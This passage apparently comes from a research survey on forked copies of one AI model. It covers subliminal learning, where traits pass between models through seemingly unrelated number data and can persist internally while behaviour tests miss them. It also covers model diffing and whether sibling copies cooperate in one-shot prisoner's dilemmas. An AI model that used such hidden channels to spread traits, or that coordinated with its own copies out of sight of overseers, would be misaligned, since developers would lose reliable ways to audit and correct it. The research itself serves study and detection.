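Siblings can therefore differ in how training spreads a change through the network. C measures dependence between layers, not how much each layer changed, so the result does not show which layers differ. When Zhou moved the cut, the average C for the five pairs was highest at half the network's depth (1.80) and fell to 0.34 when only the final block came after the cut. C was positive for every pair at every depth. Lining up the models' internal coordinates before combining them hardly changed C, so a simple rotation of the internal states does not explain the result.

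Changing a single token can affect an answer. On GSM8K, Zhou forced Meta's chat version to use the base model's token at the first meaningful disagreement and then let it continue normally. It solved 71.7 per cent of these problems, compared with 74.9 per cent when it used its own token.

The released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also trained two siblings that differed in only one way. Both learned to give the same answers in four formats: plain text, two kinds of structured text, and reversed text. One sibling received its format requests in ordinary language, and the other received them as invented codes such as "DAX". The problems, target answers, adapter settings and number of training steps were identical.

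All the models produced the requested format at least 99.8 per cent of the time, and their adapters' updates were nearly equal in size. Yet learning the codes raised C by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and C rose in all six pairs of runs. This may be because the base can already interpret "answer in reverse", while the early layers have to learn what "DAX" means before the late layers can respond to it.

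Two copies can therefore pass the same tests and change by similar amounts but still work differently inside. Lubana and colleagues tried to detect differences in mechanism through loss barriers, whereas this test measures a related difference inside the network. The test covers one token at a time and a simple formatting task, so it is unclear how much it matters for longer conversations.

### Searching for differences nobody expected

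All these comparisons measure a behaviour chosen in advance. Model diffing instead searches for systematic differences without first specifying what they are. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this, starting with both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts.

One method has another language model describe how each pair of answers differs, groups similar descriptions and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". The other method runs the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for internal features that one model's answers activate more often than the other's. A language model then checks the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, recording how often the behaviour appears and how often it is stronger in the expected model.

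Both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers confirmed by counting that tables appeared in 0.7 per cent of one version's answers and 13.9 per cent of the other's. Both methods also detected harmful advice from a Qwen model trained on risky financial recommendations, although the model gave such advice on only 3.4 per cent of the new prompts.

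Neither method found the intended change in a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was female. Few of the prompts called for an answer that could show this assumption, and even those answers rarely did. To find differences between a tax lawyer's assistant and a school's assistant, the company would need to include prompts from both settings, and some differences might still not appear in the answers it collected.

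### What comparisons of released models leave open

When released siblings differ, researchers usually cannot tell why. Tülu-3 and Hermes-3 differ in their data, training algorithms and amount of training, and in many smaller choices such as the learning rate and which checkpoint to release. Huang and Cai acknowledge that data, objectives, duration and model size change together in their lineages, and Zhou gives a similar warning about the seven descendants.

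Developers' choices about which models to release could also make models with a common base look more alike than they are. If every developer discards models that score poorly on the same well-known benchmarks, the released ones will have similar scores on those benchmarks even if their other behaviour varies widely.

*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on how differently two models behave. The bound is the difference between the response patterns that their training aims at, plus each model's error in learning its own pattern. Two models that have learned the same target well must therefore behave alike on the prompts that the target covers, however far apart their weights are. Models with different targets can remain different even if both have learned perfectly. The bound does not allow the reverse inference, from similar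 behaviour to similar targets.

Comparing Tülu-3 with Hermes-3 may exaggerate how much the thousand assistants would diverge, because the assistants would share their algorithm, settings and developer. The comparison could also understate the divergence, because the assistants would continue learning long after developers stop training and release a model.

Controlled experiments can separate these causes by changing one at a time, as Lu and colleagues did when they varied only a short stretch of pretraining text. Testing every combination of two data streams, two algorithms and two training lengths, with three seeds each, would take 24 runs from one checkpoint.

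## Traits passed between models through generated data

Another way to test what two models have in common is to train one on the other's output. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model trained this way can acquire one of its teacher's traits even when the training data seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. It could affect the company's thousand assistants, since a customer might paste in text that another copy wrote.

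In the main experiment, the teacher is a language model instructed to love owls. It continues short lists of random numbers, and the experimenters discard every answer that contains anything but numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the answers. The experimenters then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student starts from the same model but never sees the instruction. It names the owl as its favourite animal more often after fine-tuning than before.

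Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their student named the cat in 91.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 3.1 per cent for the original model and 2.9 per cent for a student whose teacher had no instruction about cats.

Cloud and colleagues found that traits did not transfer between different base models unless the two models behaved alike. This suggests a test for forks. If training one fork on numbers generated by another still changes the first fork's preferences, the two probably still share internal structure.

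### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about shared starting weights, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and further training moves the teacher by a small displacement D. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JD. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, it moves by

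s = η · JᵀJD

The inner product of this step with D shows whether it leads towards the teacher:

D · s = η · DᵀJᵀJD = η · ‖JD‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever inputs the experimenter chose.

For example, suppose a network has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2), and the teacher's weights change by (0.3, −0.1). The teacher's output rises by 0.1. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.01, 0.02). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the inner product of the two changes is still positive, at 0.001. If the teacher's weights had changed by (0.2, −0.1) instead, its output would have stayed the same and the student's weights would not have changed.

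This movement can give the student the teacher's trait. If the teacher acquired its love of owls in one small gradient step, D points in the direction that lowers the loss used to train that trait. A student step with a positive inner product with D also lowers that loss, even though the student was trained only on numbers.

The argument assumes identical starting weights, a teacher whose weights have changed so little that J is nearly constant, and a single small step of plain gradient descent on the teacher's exact outputs. If the starting weights differ, so do the two Jacobians, and the inner product can be negative. The owl experiment doesn't fit these assumptions well. Its student learns from sampled numbers over many steps, and a teacher that is only given an instruction has unchanged weights. But Cloud and colleagues also found transfer from fine-tuned teachers, whose weights had changed.

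In a smaller experiment that is closer to the theorem, Li and colleagues gave a digit classifier some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher to classify digits and a student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. A student that started from the teacher's initial weights then classified 75.2 per cent of real digits correctly, while one that started from different weights scored 9.5 per cent, which is about chance.

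Li and colleagues extended the theory to many steps. One part of each update always helps, and they argue that the other parts, which can point in any direction, average out. Zhang and Chen found a limit to this in their own small networks, where transfer first grew as the teacher moved farther from the shared weights, then weakened once the teacher had moved so far that J was no longer nearly constant.

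### Transfer without common ancestry

A study from October 2026 challenges the claim that teacher and student need a common origin. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small language models whose starting weights and pretraining data they could vary separately. They trained students on number lists and compared them with control students, whose lists came from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise among those students:

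| Teacher and student | Pythia: share of students | Pythia: median rise (points) | OLMo: share of students | OLMo: median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different starting weights and data | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

"Different data" means a different order for the Pythia models and a different collection of text for the OLMo models. Transfer also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would produce.

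These results refute the claim that transfer requires common ancestry, but ancestry may still matter. The medians leave out every student that failed to beat all the controls, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller. The models had between 160 million and about 1 billion weights and no chat training, and the target animals were among those they already favoured. Pythia and OLMo also split text into tokens similarly. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

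Part of the signal may be simple enough for unrelated models to share. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number occurred. When the student and teacher were the same model, 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. If models trained on similar text associate the same numbers with the same animals, these frequencies could affect a student with any starting weights.

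The researchers also trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in text the students had written. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and using the same model for teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. This is weaker evidence about hidden signals than the number lists are, because the method gives the student the teacher's probability for each animal's name. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the training loss left almost no transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one.

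The evidence now suggests that a student can learn a little from an unrelated teacher's numbers, but usually learns much more from a teacher with the same weights. Some follow-up work still treats a shared base model as a requirement, including *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026).

### Competing explanations

The theorem leaves open how the transfer works in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) reports that the instruction given to the teacher acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along this vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

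In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found such a vector only in students whose teachers had been altered by adding one. Students whose teachers were given an instruction instead acquired the preference without the vector. They argue that the signal depends on accidental connections in the weights, not on meaningful ones (such as a cat lover writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives). As evidence, they report that adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. Only closely related models would share accidental connections, so this account does not easily explain the transfer that Tang and colleagues found between unrelated models.

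Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to low-rank adapters. In their runs it was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues saw the same in Pythia.

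Feng and colleagues also strengthened the transfer by penalising large changes to the weights. The adapters and weight penalties that keep an assistant close to the base model could therefore make it more likely to pick up traits from text generated by another copy.

Traits often pass imprecisely from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on a teacher's output changed the probability of 30 answers, such as colours or cities. In 75.3 per cent of 900 tests, another answer gained more probability than the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than "emerald".

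A student model may also acquire a topic from its teacher without the teacher's attitude to it. When Amjith and colleagues asked student models which animal they loved, those whose teacher hated cats named the cat 39 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for those whose teacher loved cats and 8 per cent for the original model. The teacher's attitude made a much larger difference for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite 65 per cent of the time when their teacher loved it but only 3 per cent when their teacher hated it. Two assistants that learned from each other might therefore come to mention the same things without agreeing about them.

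### Ten generations of students

In September 2026, Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives when each student becomes the teacher of the next. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls. Each copy wrote number lists to train a student, which wrote lists to train another student, and so on for ten generations. Every student began as a copy of the original model.

The researchers counted how often each model mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal. They also measured how far its internal activity had shifted in the direction that owl training had moved the teachers:

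| Generation | Answers that mention owls | Internal shift, relative to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | about 75% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Most of the loss came in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers, and the decay then slowed. Between generations 1 and 5, each student kept on average 86 per cent of its predecessor's owl mentions and 95.5 per cent of the internal shift. Between generations 5 and 10, the figures were 93 and 98.5 per cent. The internal shift closely followed a curve that falls by about 7 per cent each time the number of generations doubles. If that continued, 45 per cent of the teacher's shift would remain after 100 generations, but ten generations are too few to show whether the trait eventually disappears.

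A test of behaviour could miss the trait. Without the model's default system prompt (its standing instructions), the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but they still had the internal shift. Adding that shift to the original model, also without the system prompt, made it mention owls in 18.9 per cent of its answers.

These rates may not be typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their answers passed the filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, that share ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. In another chain, the teacher produced so few usable lists that the trait did not take hold. The fresh start in each generation also matters, because long-lived forks would keep all their earlier changes.

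### Siblings that learn from each other

The theorem's argument extends to two siblings that have both moved a little from their checkpoint. If their weights differ by d and one imitates the other's outputs, the gap after one step is

d ← (I − η · JᵀJ) · d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves d unchanged. This is the earlier recursion with JᵀJ in place of the curvature. Because JᵀJ has no negative curvature, a sufficiently small step cannot drive the siblings apart. With J = (1, 2) and η = 0.1, each step halves the part of the gap that lies along (1, 2) and leaves the part along (2, −1) alone. Imitation therefore removes only differences that affect the outputs used for training, whereas periodic weight averaging removes the whole gap.

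So forks trained on each other's outputs could move back toward each other. But the calculation applies to models whose weights are close together. In the experiments above, each student starts from an unmodified model, and no experiment trains two long-separated forks on each other's text. The assistants would also keep learning from their own customers, which could push them apart faster than imitation brought them together.

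Zhang and Chen tested a simple case by forking an image classifier trained to recognise digits and clothing. They trained one copy further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped, and trained another copy to match the first one's outputs on digits only. In a narrow network, the second copy made the swap about 41 per cent as often as the first. The figure was lower in wider networks and almost zero in small convolutional networks, but 95 per cent in a simulated quantum network. A shared checkpoint is therefore not enough to pass on a trait if the outputs reveal little of what changed.

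Some evidence suggests that separately trained language models keep the structure on which transfer depends. Blank and colleagues compared OLMo-3-7B Instruct and Think, the siblings with very different patterns of yielding to users. They gave each model its own internal vector for a trait and tested how well the model predicted text or lists of numbers from a teacher with that trait. The vector improved the predictions even when the teacher was the other sibling. The test involved no training, so it does not show that either sibling would acquire the other's traits.

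A failed transfer would not prove that two sibling models had lost their common structure. Tang and colleagues compared checkpoints from a single Pythia pretraining run and found that the ability to pass on a preference develops separately from the ability to acquire one. Numbers generated by the checkpoint at step 85,000 had a stronger effect on later checkpoints than on that checkpoint itself. If one assistant did not respond to another's numbers, the company would first have to check whether it responded to any model's numbers.

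## Whether forked models would make the same choices

Forks of one assistant may have to deal with each other on behalf of different customers. Suppose the lawyer's copy and the school's copy share a limited amount of computing time. Each can take only what it needs (cooperate) or as much as it can get (defect), and neither learns the other's choice until both have chosen. With the following payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma:

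| This copy's choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

If two forked copies play a prisoner's dilemma, each might get 2 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. Defecting earns a copy one point more than cooperating, whatever the other copy does. But copies that always choose alike can only both cooperate or both defect, which seems to give each of them a reason to cooperate. That reason weakens as further training makes the copies less alike.

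### Two views of the dilemma

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma is the same as Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and gets a million if some process predicts that they will leave it. One way to predict a person's choice is to watch a replica of them in the same situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner is such a replica, though perhaps a poor one.

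Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected payoff, given that one has chosen it. Let p be the probability that the two copies act alike, whichever act this copy chooses. The expected payoffs are then

cooperate: 2p + 0 · (1 − p) = 2p

defect: 1 · p + 3 · (1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Cooperating is better when p exceeds 3/4. At p = 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.2. Lewis gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the gain from defecting divided by the gain from the other's cooperation. Here these gains are 1 and 2, so r is 1/2. If the gains are instead a thousand dollars and a million dollars, the threshold is only 0.5005, so even a very unreliable replica is good enough.

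Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes. One copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so the other cooperates with some probability q either way. Cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 1 + 2q, so defecting is always worth one point more. The theory therefore recommends defecting at every p, even when the copies are certain to act alike.

Lewis took the causal side, because a prisoner who defects does better than the same prisoner would have done by cooperating. Supporters of the evidential view reply that those who cooperate with like-minded partners can expect to do better than those who defect. Leslie (1991), who disagreed with Lewis, imagined a person with an exact double in another part of the universe. If the person throws a stone, the double is certain to throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as good as real causation for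 getting things done. But his argument relies on that certainty, and forks with different training aren't certain to act alike.

### Agreement is not the same as evidence

Experiments on forks could help estimate p, but they can't settle which theory is right. The agreement rate alone is not enough to estimate p, because p depends on what one copy's choice reveals about the other's.

Two forks that each independently cooperate 90 per cent of the time agree in 82 per cent of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). This is above 3/4, but neither choice is evidence about the other, because the second fork cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever the first does. Cooperating is worth 1.8 on average and defecting 2.8, so both theories recommend defecting. Lewis also notes that the theories do not conflict if both partners tend to choose at random.

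With these payoffs, evidential reasoning favours cooperating only when

P(other cooperates | this one cooperates) − P(other cooperates | this one defects) > 1/2

If both forks cooperate equally often, the left side equals Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance. Suppose two forks both cooperate in 88 per cent of cases, both defect in 8 per cent and make different choices in the other 4 per cent. Each still cooperates 90 per cent of the time, but kappa is now 0.78. Cooperating is worth about 1.96 and defecting 1.4.

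Two networks that produce their answers separately can still give evidence about each other's choices if they share an unknown tendency. Suppose two identical copies either both cooperate 95 per cent of the time or both cooperate 5 per cent of the time, and one copy assigns these possibilities equal probability. Its own choice is then evidence of which rate they share. The other copy cooperates with probability 0.905 if this one does, and 0.095 if it doesn't. If the copy were already certain that the rate was 95 per cent, its choice would give no further evidence about the other's, although the two would still agree 90.5 per cent of the time.

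*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of agents that don't fully know how they make decisions, and so treat their own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar partner will do the same. The paper reports that agents based on large AI models consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned ahead.

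### When forks can observe how similar they are

Similar agents can cooperate without evidential reasoning. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) models two people who each choose a policy to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are, and cooperates if that number is at or below its own threshold. The number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy.

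If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and earn 2 points. If one person lowers their threshold to 0.8, the gap becomes 0.2. Their policy now defects 40 per cent of the time, which gains them 0.4 points, but the other policy defects 20 per cent of the time, which loses them 0.4 points. The change therefore gains them nothing, and they would lose points if the benefit from cooperation were larger. Causal reasoning can support cooperation here because changing one policy changes the other's input.

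The number must be credible and reflect how the policies make this particular decision, so the distance between two forks' weights would be a poor measure.

Further learning can also undermine cooperation. When Oesterheld and colleagues started with random policies and trained each in turn to respond best to the other, the policies generally ended up defecting. They partly cooperated when they were first trained to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies. Assistants trained by reinforcement learning on their interactions with each other could have the same problem. If their choices are independent, defecting scores one point more on average, so training would favour it even though all the copies would do better if they all cooperated.

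### Near ties and random sampling

A small difference in weights is most likely to change a network's choice when the network scores two options almost equally. Let m be the network's score for cooperating minus its score for defecting, and suppose it always picks the option with the higher score. A fork changes its choice only if further training moves m past zero.

Suppose training shifts m in each fork by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. If m was 0.3 at the split, the forks agree 99.7 per cent of the time. If m was 0.05, they agree only 57 per cent of the time, although their weights have changed just as much.

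The dilemma itself can create a near tie between cooperating and defecting. If one fork estimates p at 0.76 and its sibling estimates it at 0.74, evidential reasoning leads the first to cooperate and the second to defect, even though the two options differ by only 0.04 points for each fork.

Even identical networks can disagree, because language models usually pick their words at random according to the probabilities they compute. If a network cooperates with probability x, two independent runs agree with probability x² + (1 − x)². The network divides its scores for the options by a setting called temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes its choices less random. If the scores for cooperating and not cooperating differ by 1, two identical networks agree 61 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 79 per cent at 0.5. At temperature zero they always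 agree, apart from rounding differences. Models that write out their reasoning first make many random choices, and an early one can lead to a different conclusion.

The company could reduce this disagreement by giving the copies the same random numbers. Two forks that cooperate with probabilities 0.90 and 0.88 agree 80 per cent of the time if they use separate random numbers, but 98 per cent of the time if each cooperates whenever a shared random number between 0 and 1 falls below its own probability. This works for a single choice, but in longer answers the shared numbers would no longer keep the copies' choices matched once their texts differed.

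### Experiments with copies and strangers

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models the dilemma with the payoffs used here. They told each model how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten responses at each level. Many models treated this percentage as the chance that the partner would copy their choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise decide independently. On that reading, the evidential threshold is 50 per cent, equivalent to p = 3/4.

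When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, so copies can make the same choice without cooperating. In one response at 100 per cent, it reasoned that both players would think the same way and therefore both defect.

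Copies of the same model also disagreed in these tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, so two independent runs would agree only 58 per cent of the time. In two responses at 50 per cent similarity, Kimi K2.6 calculated that the options were tied, but it cooperated in one and defected in the other.

However, Kundu and colleagues made up the similarity figures in these runs, so the results show how models respond to a claim about similarity, not how similarly they choose. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when they were told the figure came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. In a later test, the researchers measured how often five models agreed on moral or personality questions and told them the result. The models then earned an average of about 1.7 points each, close to the 2 points for full cooperation. But agreement on such questions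 is not an estimate of p for this decision.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models by having each play games once against a copy of itself, without communication. Both copies were told that their partner was the same model. A score of 0 means the copies did as well as standard game theory predicts, and 1 means they reached the best joint outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the openly released models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. With the payoffs used, a score of 0.5 would mean the copies cooperated half the time on average. When the best outcome required the copies to choose differently, several models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to make the same choice.

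Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared copies with strangers more directly. They asked 16 models to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city, 50 times each under three conditions. The table shows how often two independent answers matched:

| Condition | Same model | Different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 58% | 36% | 14% |
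| Reward for matching | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Reward for differing | 27% | 8% | 4% |

Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy changed the raw agreement rates by only about 2 percentage points. Lower temperatures made copies agree more often in all three conditions, and higher temperatures made them agree less. The raw rates don't show whether one copy's choice is evidence about the other's. Ballestero and colleagues include a few related models, such as Phi-4 and its reasoning version, but do not analyse them as a group.

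*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 open models, including each model with itself. It used CKA to measure how similar the models' internal representations were. In a game where players contribute to a shared fund, its regression predicts that players would finish with about 35 per cent more money if CKA rose from 0 to 1. The link between similarity and cooperation remained after controlling for whether the two models were identical or from the same family. But the players saw each other's choices and reasoning after each of five rounds, so they could respond to what their partner had done. In a one-shot dilemma, they would have to rely on similarity alone.

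Some indirect evidence suggests that further training could lead siblings to make different choices. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less than other models in economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma. A fork that received such training might therefore defect where its sibling cooperates. Released siblings also differ in which questions they give in to user pressure on, so two forks with the same average cooperation rate could still cooperate in different situations.

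No published experiment appears to have tested separately trained siblings against each other in the one-shot dilemma. The company could run one by giving two of its assistants many versions of the dilemma, varying the wording and stakes, and sampling each assistant's answer several times per version. Repeating one version would not be enough, because separate random draws from two fixed networks are always independent. The company could then calculate kappa across the versions and compare it with the threshold of one half for these payoffs. But kappa would describe an assistant's evidence about its sibling only if the assistant could not tell in advance how each version would affect its own choice.
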